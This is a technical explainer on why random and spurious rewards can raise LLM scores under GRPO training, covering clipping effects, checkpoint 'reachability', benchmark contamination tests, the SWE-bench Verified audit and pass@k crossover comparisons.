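Suppose four rollouts receive the random rewards 1, 0, 1, 0. Their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 are equally likely and would reverse every sign, so each rollout's expected advantage is zero, regardless of its content. If the update were proportional to the advantage, the average update would also be zero.

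GRPO usually makes several updates with one batch of rollouts. In these runs the model wrote 1,024 responses at a time, and the algorithm used them in eight portions of 128. By the second portion, the model has already changed a little since it wrote the responses. For each token, let $w$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With advantage $A$ and clipping threshold $\epsilon$, GRPO maximises

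$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Two cases then stop contributing to the update. If $A$ is positive and $w$ is already above $1+\epsilon$, raising the token's probability further would not increase the objective. If $A$ is negative and $w$ is already below $1-\epsilon$, lowering it further would not help either. Every other token contributes $A\nabla w$, where $\nabla w$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely.

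Let $\mu$ be the average size of the upward pushes, meaning the probability of a positive advantage times its average value. The downward pushes average $-\mu$, because the two must cancel. Taking the average over the coin flips gives

$$\text{average push} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla w & \text{if } w < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le w \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla w & \text{if } w > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

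Inside the range, upward and downward pushes cancel as before. Below it only the upward pushes remain, and above it only the downward ones. Clipping therefore pulls tokens that have drifted out of the range back towards it. (The derivation treats $A$ and $w$ as independent. That is reasonable here, because each response is used in only one of the eight portions, so its own reward has not yet affected its ratio.)

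The range is a ratio, so it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to exceed the upper limit. No probability can be above 1, so clipping never pushes this token down. It can only push the token up, if its probability falls below 0.72. A token that had a probability of 0.01 exceeds its upper limit above 0.012, so a tiny chance increase can make clipping push it down. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping makes the model concentrate on what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that is code, which happens to work well. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, traces the idea to the developers of the DAPO training recipe, who had noticed that the upper limit makes it hard to raise the probability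 of unlikely tokens.

To test this, the team removed clipping in three ways: by deleting it from the objective, or by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch of responses was used for only one update and $w$ stayed at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised the average probability of the model's tokens, its use of code and its score. Without clipping, they gave no reliable gain. But the changes in batch size also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could by itself have prevented a gain. Deleting the clipping term did not reduce the number of updates, and the results of those runs varied widely, with some still reaching high accuracy. This suggests that clipping made the gain more consistent, but it doesn't show that the gain depends on clipping. Shao and colleagues called their account a conjecture in the first version of the paper, but stated it more firmly in the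 abstract of the revised version, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Too little clipping, or too weak a model?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and came to a different conclusion. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also tried tighter thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. At every setting, some runs failed, and those that succeeded ended at about 70 percent.

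They also found that clipping affected about 0.1 percent of tokens on average and never more than 0.2 percent. From this they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal.

This calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping account than the unclipped runs that improved. It compares the sizes of the two parts, but with random rewards the ordinary part keeps changing direction and largely cancels out. Over $n$ updates, its sum grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum of a steady bias grows with $n$. A steady bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about $17^2$, or 289, updates, so a small bias could still matter over a long run if it is steady enough.

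Chen and colleagues see clipping mainly as a stabiliser. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent accuracy on MATH-500 within 100 training steps, but its accuracy collapsed around step 150. The Qwen model's output became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. Scores could rise in both cases, so more predictable output does not explain the gains either.

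Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. With true rewards, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct rollouts receive a total advantage of

$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

Random rewards give correct rollouts an expected total advantage of zero, so on average they lose all the advantage that accurate rewards would give them. In a group of 16 rollouts, the average loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The loss also varies less from group to group when 14 are correct.

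This helps explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but not why they improve. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 loses just as little as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that in a strong model, a smaller share of the loss comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones, but this still describes a smaller loss rather than a source of gain.

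The experiments fit the general pattern, but the formula explains that pattern less well. The distilled Llama model, which was much stronger than ordinary Llama models of its size, improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When the training problems were harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B still gained early in training.

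Not every team has found the effect. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes lowered performance. Oertell's team used different training problems, shorter responses, smaller batches and a learning rate one fifth as large, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

### Identical rewards, different models

A model's strength could affect the results of training on coin-flip rewards, because a stronger model writes more correct responses for the coin to reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ruled this out for one pair of models by giving both the same responses. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a later phase with more selective, task-focused data.

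Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same coin-flip rewards, for 500 updates. They repeated each combination 16 times and tested the resulting models on 200 other generated problems.

| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
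| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, even though the coin rewarded the same right and wrong answers for both checkpoints. In its best run, it reached 80 percent by training on responses from a model that solved 2.5 percent of the test problems. The 16 runs in that group gained only 4.5 points on average, so most can't have come close to 80 percent. Still, the responses can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints, so something in the later one made it easier to improve.

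Mao and colleagues call this property reachability. It is the best average score that training can achieve from a given starting point, with a fixed budget and a fixed set of permitted methods:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[S(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $B$ the training budget, $\mathfrak{A}$ the set of permitted training methods, $U$ the randomness in training, and $S$ the test score. If the permitted methods may not use feedback about correctness, they include random-reward training, so its average gain is a lower bound on how much such methods could improve the model.

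Updates that average zero can still improve a model, partly because scores do not respond evenly to changes in parameters. Suppose a model uses a good method in 12 percent of its responses, a log-odds of −2. A random update raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 with equal chance, so the share becomes 27 or 5 percent. The average is 16 percent, higher than before, although the average change in log-odds was zero. Starting from 88 percent, the same updates would lower the average to 84 percent. Random training can therefore change a model's average behaviour, in a direction that depends on where the model starts.

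### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues then trained OLMo-2 checkpoints from many points in its development, once with true rewards and once with random ones. This time each model trained on its own responses. They describe three stages:

| Stage | Checkpoint | Average gain, true rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | After 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
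| Receptive | After 3,896 billion tokens, the end of main pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | After 5 billion more tokens of mid-training | Large | +26.8 |

At the receptive stage, nearly all the gain depended on rewarding correct answers. After a little more mid-training, random rewards could also produce large gains. The mid-training data included problems similar to those in the test, so the model may have learned methods it did not yet use reliably.

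The third stage is less steady than its name, "autodidactic," suggests. Its average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. OLMo-3-7B went through a similar sequence but started later, while the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never got past the receptive stage.

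The training prompts also affect the result. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, a checkpoint's score rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random tokens, its score always stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Without real questions, the model had no correct answers to learn. The instruction was apparently enough to make it write something like a mathematical solution, and random updates could then strengthen a useful way of doing so. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

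Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow, since the model may only have become more consistent at giving answers it could already produce. Responses were also limited to 96 tokens, so some of the gain may come from finishing within that limit.

A rival explanation of the Qwen gains is that training helps the model recall memorised test answers. Wu and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) both argue for this, and it fits with Qwen's gains from spurious rewards on AIME 2024 largely vanishing on AIME 2025. It can't easily explain the comparison model's gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, but the two models may have improved for different reasons.

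### What a gain in the control rules out

If no part of a training run uses the verifier, the run cannot depend on which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. At every step, the two models write the same responses and receive the same rewards and updates. Any gain must therefore come from the base model, the prompts and the training algorithm.

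A large gain in the control therefore means that a team can't tell from the score alone whether the content of the true rewards caused the gain seen with them, since something else in the set-up can produce a rise of that size. This also weakens the common argument that a verifier must be working because the benchmark score went up. Lambert warns in Interconnects that a buggy verifier may change a model in much the same way as random rewards do.

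For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain from correct rewards exceeds the gain from random rewards by 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, but this difference may not measure how much the model learned from correct rewards, because the two effects can overlap. Suppose a base model solves 50 of 100 problems. Training with random rewards leads it to write more code, which solves 20 more. Training with correct rewards instead improves its reasoning in words, which solves 29 more, including the same 20. The difference is 9 problems, although the model learned to solve all 29 from the correct rewards. The changes in code use suggest that something like this happened in the real runs.

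Subtraction can also give too high a figure. Random rewards lowered the average score at some of the OLMo checkpoints, by up to 11.8 points, and subtracting a negative change credits the true rewards with more than the entire gain. The difference also depends on when training stops. For the Qwen model, it was 13.2 points after 150 steps instead of 7.7. Format rewards were ahead of random ones at step 150 but behind them by step 300.

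A small gain in the control is easier to interpret, if the team has repeated the control run enough times. When reinforcement learning started from the OLMo-2 checkpoint at the end of main pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3, so the model clearly needed information about correctness to improve that much. This doesn't show that it acquired a new ability, because correct rewards may have been necessary to pick out rare successes that the base model could already produce.

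### Running the control on more than one model

The control should use the same base model, prompts, sampling settings and number of updates as the run it is compared with. Changing the prompts alone can change the result. Mao and colleagues describe a study by Clay and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math was trained with random rewards. It improved when it trained on mathematics questions, but when it trained on ordinary chat messages, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

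One control run is not enough. If random rewards produce a large gain in half of all runs, as they did at the most responsive OLMo checkpoint, a single run has an even chance of missing the effect, while four runs would all miss it only one time in sixteen. The team should report the average and the spread, because the best run can be misleading. Picking the best of eight runs by test score also reintroduces information about which answers are correct. That choice conveys at most three bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$, but at that OLMo checkpoint it could have raised the reported score from an average of about 40 percent to 77.5 percent.

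It also helps to repeat both the true-reward run and the control on models from other families. Shao and colleagues did this for two published methods that don't need a full answer key. One uses majority votes on unlabelled test questions as rewards, and the other trains on one example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve Llama and OLMo models. A team that tested only Qwen models could have mistaken a quirk of those models for a property of the method.

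The additional models need room to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely changed with any reward, including the true one, so a control run with no gain on that model would mean little. A model's family also doesn't reliably predict how it will respond. Ordinary Llama models got worse with random rewards while a distilled one improved, and OLMo-2 went from almost no response to a large one within 5 billion tokens of training. Tests on other families can show how widely a method works, but they can't replace a control on the base model whose gain is in question.

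## Checking whether the test was in the training data

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so one explanation for the gains they produce is that training helps the model recall answers it had already memorised. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, which contains copies of many benchmarks, often with worked solutions.

### How a memorised answer can stay hidden

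What a model recalls depends on the text around the question. On a web page, the solution often follows the question directly, but an evaluator usually puts the question inside a chat template. Wu and colleagues showed that the template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, and they also measured its effect on recall. When they gave the model only the first 60 percent of each question, its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6 percent of the questions without the template and 20.2 percent with it. Training that gets the model used to the template may therefore bring back answers it had already stored.

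Recall can also be unreliable even when nothing blocks it. Suppose a model recalls the answer to each of 100 test questions on only three attempts out of ten. If training makes it give the remembered answer nine times out of ten, its score rises by 60 points without any improvement in its reasoning.

Wu and colleagues use GRPO's clipping rule to explain how random rewards could do this. On MATH-500, the model gives high probabilities to the digits in its answers, and clipping can only raise the probabilities of such likely tokens. On newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical digit has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping can raise or lower it, and these effects roughly cancel. Like other explanations based on clipping, this one is weakened by the fact that Chen and colleagues often saw gains without clipping. A high probability is also weak evidence that the model memorized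 the answer, because a model that has just worked out a result usually gives its digits high probabilities when repeating it.

### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination directly by cutting each question short and having the model continue it without a template, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the question word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers $n > 1$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the words up to $n > 1$, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

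The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60 percent of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
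| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably could not have completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word unless they were in its training data. The test is weaker evidence that the model memorized the answers, because a model that has reconstructed a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. If the model had solved the completed questions at its usual rate of 72.2 percent, and none of the others, it would have answered about 39 percent of the set correctly, but it answered 53.6 percent correctly. Recalled answers could explain the difference, but the completed questions may also be easier than average, and the model can still reach the right answer after completing a question slightly wrong.

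The result depends on how much of each question the model is shown. With 80 percent visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7 percent of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10 percent. The organisers wrote those questions after both models' training data ended, but the last few words of a problem are often easy to guess.

### Arithmetic from a generator

Wu and colleagues (AAAI, an AI conference, 2026) then asked whether random rewards still help when the model has no memorized answers to recall. They wrote a program to generate a set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes of them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to calculate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for validation.

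The answers are numbers such as 8586.00036544592, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. Wu and colleagues instead rewarded an answer $a$ by how close it came to the correct value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

| Reward | Effect on validation problems |
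|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily, and passed the best of 16 attempts by the base model |
| Random | Unstable, with little or no lasting gain |
| Matching a common wrong answer | Much the same as random |
| Inverted ($1-r$) | Collapsed quickly |

The small gains from random and incorrect rewards on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination. They argue that if mathematical strength had produced those gains, the same rewards would have worked on clean problems too.

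However, the new benchmark differs from MATH-500 in more than the chance of a leak. Its score measures closeness, so an answer of 8,600 to the problem above is off by 14 and still earns about 0.5. The code reasoning that Shao and colleagues identified also helps little with long decimals, since the model can't run its programs, so their explanation would predict a small gain here just as contamination would. The experiment shows that random rewards do not improve this model at everything, but it does not show that memory was behind the improvement on MATH-500.

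### Two years of the same competition

Comparing scores across years of a competition that sets new questions annually keeps the task more similar. Shao and colleagues tested their Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On the 2024 questions, correct rewards added 15.3 points, format rewards 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. On the 2025 questions, all rewards except the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

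This fits the completion test, in which the model reproduced six of the 30 questions from 2024 and none from 2025. But with only 30 questions a year, the gains being compared are about three questions in 2024 and at most one and a half in 2025. The two years may also differ in difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose base model could not complete any question from either year at the 60 percent cut, still averaged 5.4 percent on AIME 2024 and 0.4 percent on AIME 2025. If the 2025 questions are harder for models of this size, we would expect smaller gains on them even without a leak.

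### Looking for recall inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which first appeared in January 2026, reports a search for recall in the workings of the model itself. Its researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on incorrect rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\right)$$

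where $P(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, given everything before it. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training while the perplexity of the full text rose. The model was becoming surer of the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo models that had the same training, both figures rose. On LiveMathBench, where the completion test found no sign of a leak, the answers stayed hard for Qwen to predict.

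To find where the change happened, the researchers copied the activity of one layer at a time from the trained model into the base model and checked how many correct answers this restored. Copying the feed-forward blocks, where many researchers think the model stores facts, restored more correct answers than copying the attention blocks. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

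The researchers tested this by putting the base model's weights back into the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. They measured accuracy on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and they treat such questions from MATH-500 and MinervaMath as leaked. Accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent on the MATH-500 questions and from 88 to 72 percent on the MinervaMath questions, but stayed at 70 percent on those from LiveMathBench.

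That is a large assumption, because a model can start to get a question right for other reasons. The base model got 78 percent of the MATH-500 group right, even though the researchers had chosen those questions because it had failed them. It could evidently answer most of them already, and the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. The MinervaMath result is also hard to explain, because Wu and colleagues found almost no trace of that benchmark in the model with their completion test. Either it leaked in a form that the test misses, or resetting the layers can lower accuracy without any leak.

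Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly after training, but the researchers think this gain had a different cause. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and it got no better at completing the text of those questions. They suggest it had learned to lay out its solutions in a standard way and to use abilities it already had.

In their last experiment, the researchers used the finding to audit individual prompts. They used a small classifier to flag prompts that look memorised, based on the activity at layer 19. They then halved the activity of the 50 neurons that the classifier relied on most, but only for the flagged prompts. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 answers were no longer correct after the change. It flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions or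 the 30 from AIME 2025. This is direct evidence of a shortcut for about 15 percent of the 128 questions. The other 109 answers stayed correct, perhaps because the memory is spread over more of the network, as the researchers believe, or perhaps because those answers didn't depend on it. The layer-copying pattern was also missing in the newer Qwen3-8B, which shows signs of contamination as well.

### Gains where nothing could have leaked

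Memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because they also occur on problems that no model has seen. Mao and colleagues found them on questions about invented facts as well as on the generated arithmetic problems, again mainly at later checkpoints.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tests them on KOR-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks meant to depend as little as possible on stored knowledge. Neither model could complete any question from KOR-Bench's Operation section, even with 80 percent of the text visible. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen's score on that section from 27.2 to 53.6 percent and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2 percent. Correct rewards raised them to 82.4 and 76.0 percent. On the Cipher section, where both models did badly even with many attempts, random rewards lowered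 both scores.

They conclude that random rewards help when a model can already do the task on some of its attempts, whether or not the test was in its training data. Part of Qwen's gain on Operation probably came from better formatting, since a reward for format alone raised its score to 37.2 percent. Neither formatting nor memorization explains a good deal of the gain.

The evidence that MATH-500 leaked into the training data remains strong. Recall and better use of existing skills could both have contributed to the gains on that test, and no experiment so far has measured how much each contributed. Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

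### Training on the test itself

Test questions can also slip into the data for reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much this would help. They took benchmarks that come with separate training and test questions, trained one copy of a model on each set, and gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the advantage of the copy that trained on the test, as a share of its own score:

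$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

They repeated this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap | Fine-tuning on training questions | Fine-tuning on test questions | Gap |
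|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 42.0% | 64.2% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 79.0% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% | 23.5% | 36.8% | 36.0% |

Fine-tuning on the test made the model memorise many of its answers. Reinforcement learning on the test gave almost no advantage, probably because the reward only indicates whether the model's own answer was right, which is too little information to memorise much in five passes through the data.

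The researchers interpret a near-zero gap as a sign that the two sets of questions are so similar that a good score on the unseen set is little evidence of how widely the model can apply what it learned. A near-zero gap can't show whether the questions leaked into the pretraining data. If a model had already seen both sets, both copies would start with the same memorized material and end with equal scores. The researchers dismiss this possibility because both copies beat the untrained model, but training can also improve recall.

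They also trained the model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on groups of other problems that were progressively less similar to these. Its gain over the untrained model shrank from 7.25 points on the most similar group to −2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss is a difference of two problems, and the steady decline is better evidence than the change from gain to loss.

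### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which most developers had used to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many problems had flawed tests or descriptions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes.

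The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5 had the official fix and could change its approach as it went. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

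The two faults make each other worse. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems have flaws that make them very hard or impossible to pass honestly, which would put the ceiling for an honest score near 84 percent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 percent. Gains beyond the ceiling come mostly from information about what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. The model apparently recalled it from the software's release notes.

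OpenAI does not say how many points of any model's score came from memory, so its audit can't be used to correct old results. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorisation and no model reproduced a complete fix. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

### How to check a benchmark for leaks

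The evaluator should start by running the completion test on the base model, because later training can hide a leak. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6 percent of MATH-500 questions from the first 60 percent of the text, while the released Qwen3-14B, which had further training, completed 7.4 percent. Running the same test on a second model family, and on questions too new to have leaked, shows how many endings a model can guess without having seen them.

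If the test finds a leak, the evaluator can calculate the gain separately for questions the base model completes and those it doesn't. Suppose it completes 273 of 500 questions, and training adds 30 points on those and 5 on the other 227. The reported gain is then about 19 points, more than 16 of which come from questions the model had seen. This would be a strong reason to suspect that the leak inflated the gain, but not proof, because training may also help most with the kinds of questions that are widely copied.

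A low completion rate doesn't show that a benchmark was absent from the training data. The test detects only exact wording, so it misses questions that were paraphrased or translated, and solutions that appeared without their questions. OpenAI's method of repeated questioning can find some of these cases, but the questioner needs to know the official solution, and someone has to check that the questioner didn't reveal any of it.

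The evaluator should also measure the gain on questions written after the base model's training data ended, or on generated ones. The base model and the RL-trained model should both take the old and new questions under the same conditions. If the gain is about as large on the new questions, memory of the old ones can't explain it. If the gain shrinks, the evaluator has to find out whether the new questions are harder, for instance by giving both sets to models that show no sign of having seen either. A new competition question can be a reworked old one, so a recent date reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it.

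## Comparing the two models over many attempts

A gain that persists on new questions could still be either elicitation or acquisition, and one attempt per problem isn't enough to tell which. Researchers therefore run both models many times on each problem and plot pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, against $k$. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, the base model's pass@k should catch up to the trained model's as $k$ grows. In many experiments it does, and sometimes it ends up higher.

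### Estimating pass@k

A team could run exactly $k$ attempts per problem and note whether any succeeded, but one such trial is very noisy. The usual method is to sample a larger number of attempts, $n$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is then the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts, drawn from those $n$, that contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

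The fraction is the share of sets that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. This formula is right on average for every $k$ up to $n$. Treating the observed success rate of 0.2 as exact and calculating $1-0.8^5$ gives 0.67, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of the formula's estimates over its problems.

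### When the base model overtakes

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 0.5 chance of solving the first and a 0.05 chance of solving the second. The trained model's chances are 0.95 and 0.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model gains 20 points on a single attempt, although it can no longer solve one of the two problems. With three or more attempts, the base model is ahead, which researchers call a crossover.

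Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in almost every comparison that the trained model led at one attempt but the base model passed it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. They used six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME, and sampled 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem with the same prompt for both models. They also tested programming models and a model that solves problems about images. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

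The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including only one it had not solved before. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but adds no new ones.

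To check whether the trained model fell behind only because its output is less varied, the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its randomness matched the base model's. It still fell behind. They also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and it outperformed its base model at every $k$, which shows that the method can detect an expansion in capability when there is one.

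In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and followed it as training went on:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
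| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline over 450 steps is about 43 of the 821 test problems. At 150 steps the decline is only about 7 problems, and the choice of algorithm made as much difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms. Models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model on the test problems at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH-500. These figures don't fully support their claim that base models consistently outperform trained models at large $k$.

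### The case for longer training

The ProRL team replied in 2025 that such runs were too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer on a wider range of tasks and argued that this expands what a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

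The table above covers one kind of problem and a fairly short run, so it is limited evidence against longer training. Yang (2026) tests longer training more directly in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, a separate paper from the study of finishing, reliability and reach. On 1,060 competition problems, the released ProRL model led its base model by 11.4 points at one attempt and trailed it by 2.1 points at 128. Prolonged training therefore did not prevent a crossover on competition mathematics, but the rest of ProRL's claim remains open. Yang found no reliable crossover for the same model on short programming problems, and Wen and colleagues cite a study in which results on complex puzzles differed from those on mathematics.

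### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts, and within 1,024 attempts it would hit the answer with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$$

Random guessing would answer about 19 of the 30 problems correctly without any mathematics. A language model can do better by guessing plausible numbers. Guessing also favours the model that gives more varied answers, usually the base model. In one set of runs by Yang, a base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem over 256 attempts, while its GRPO-trained versions gave about four.

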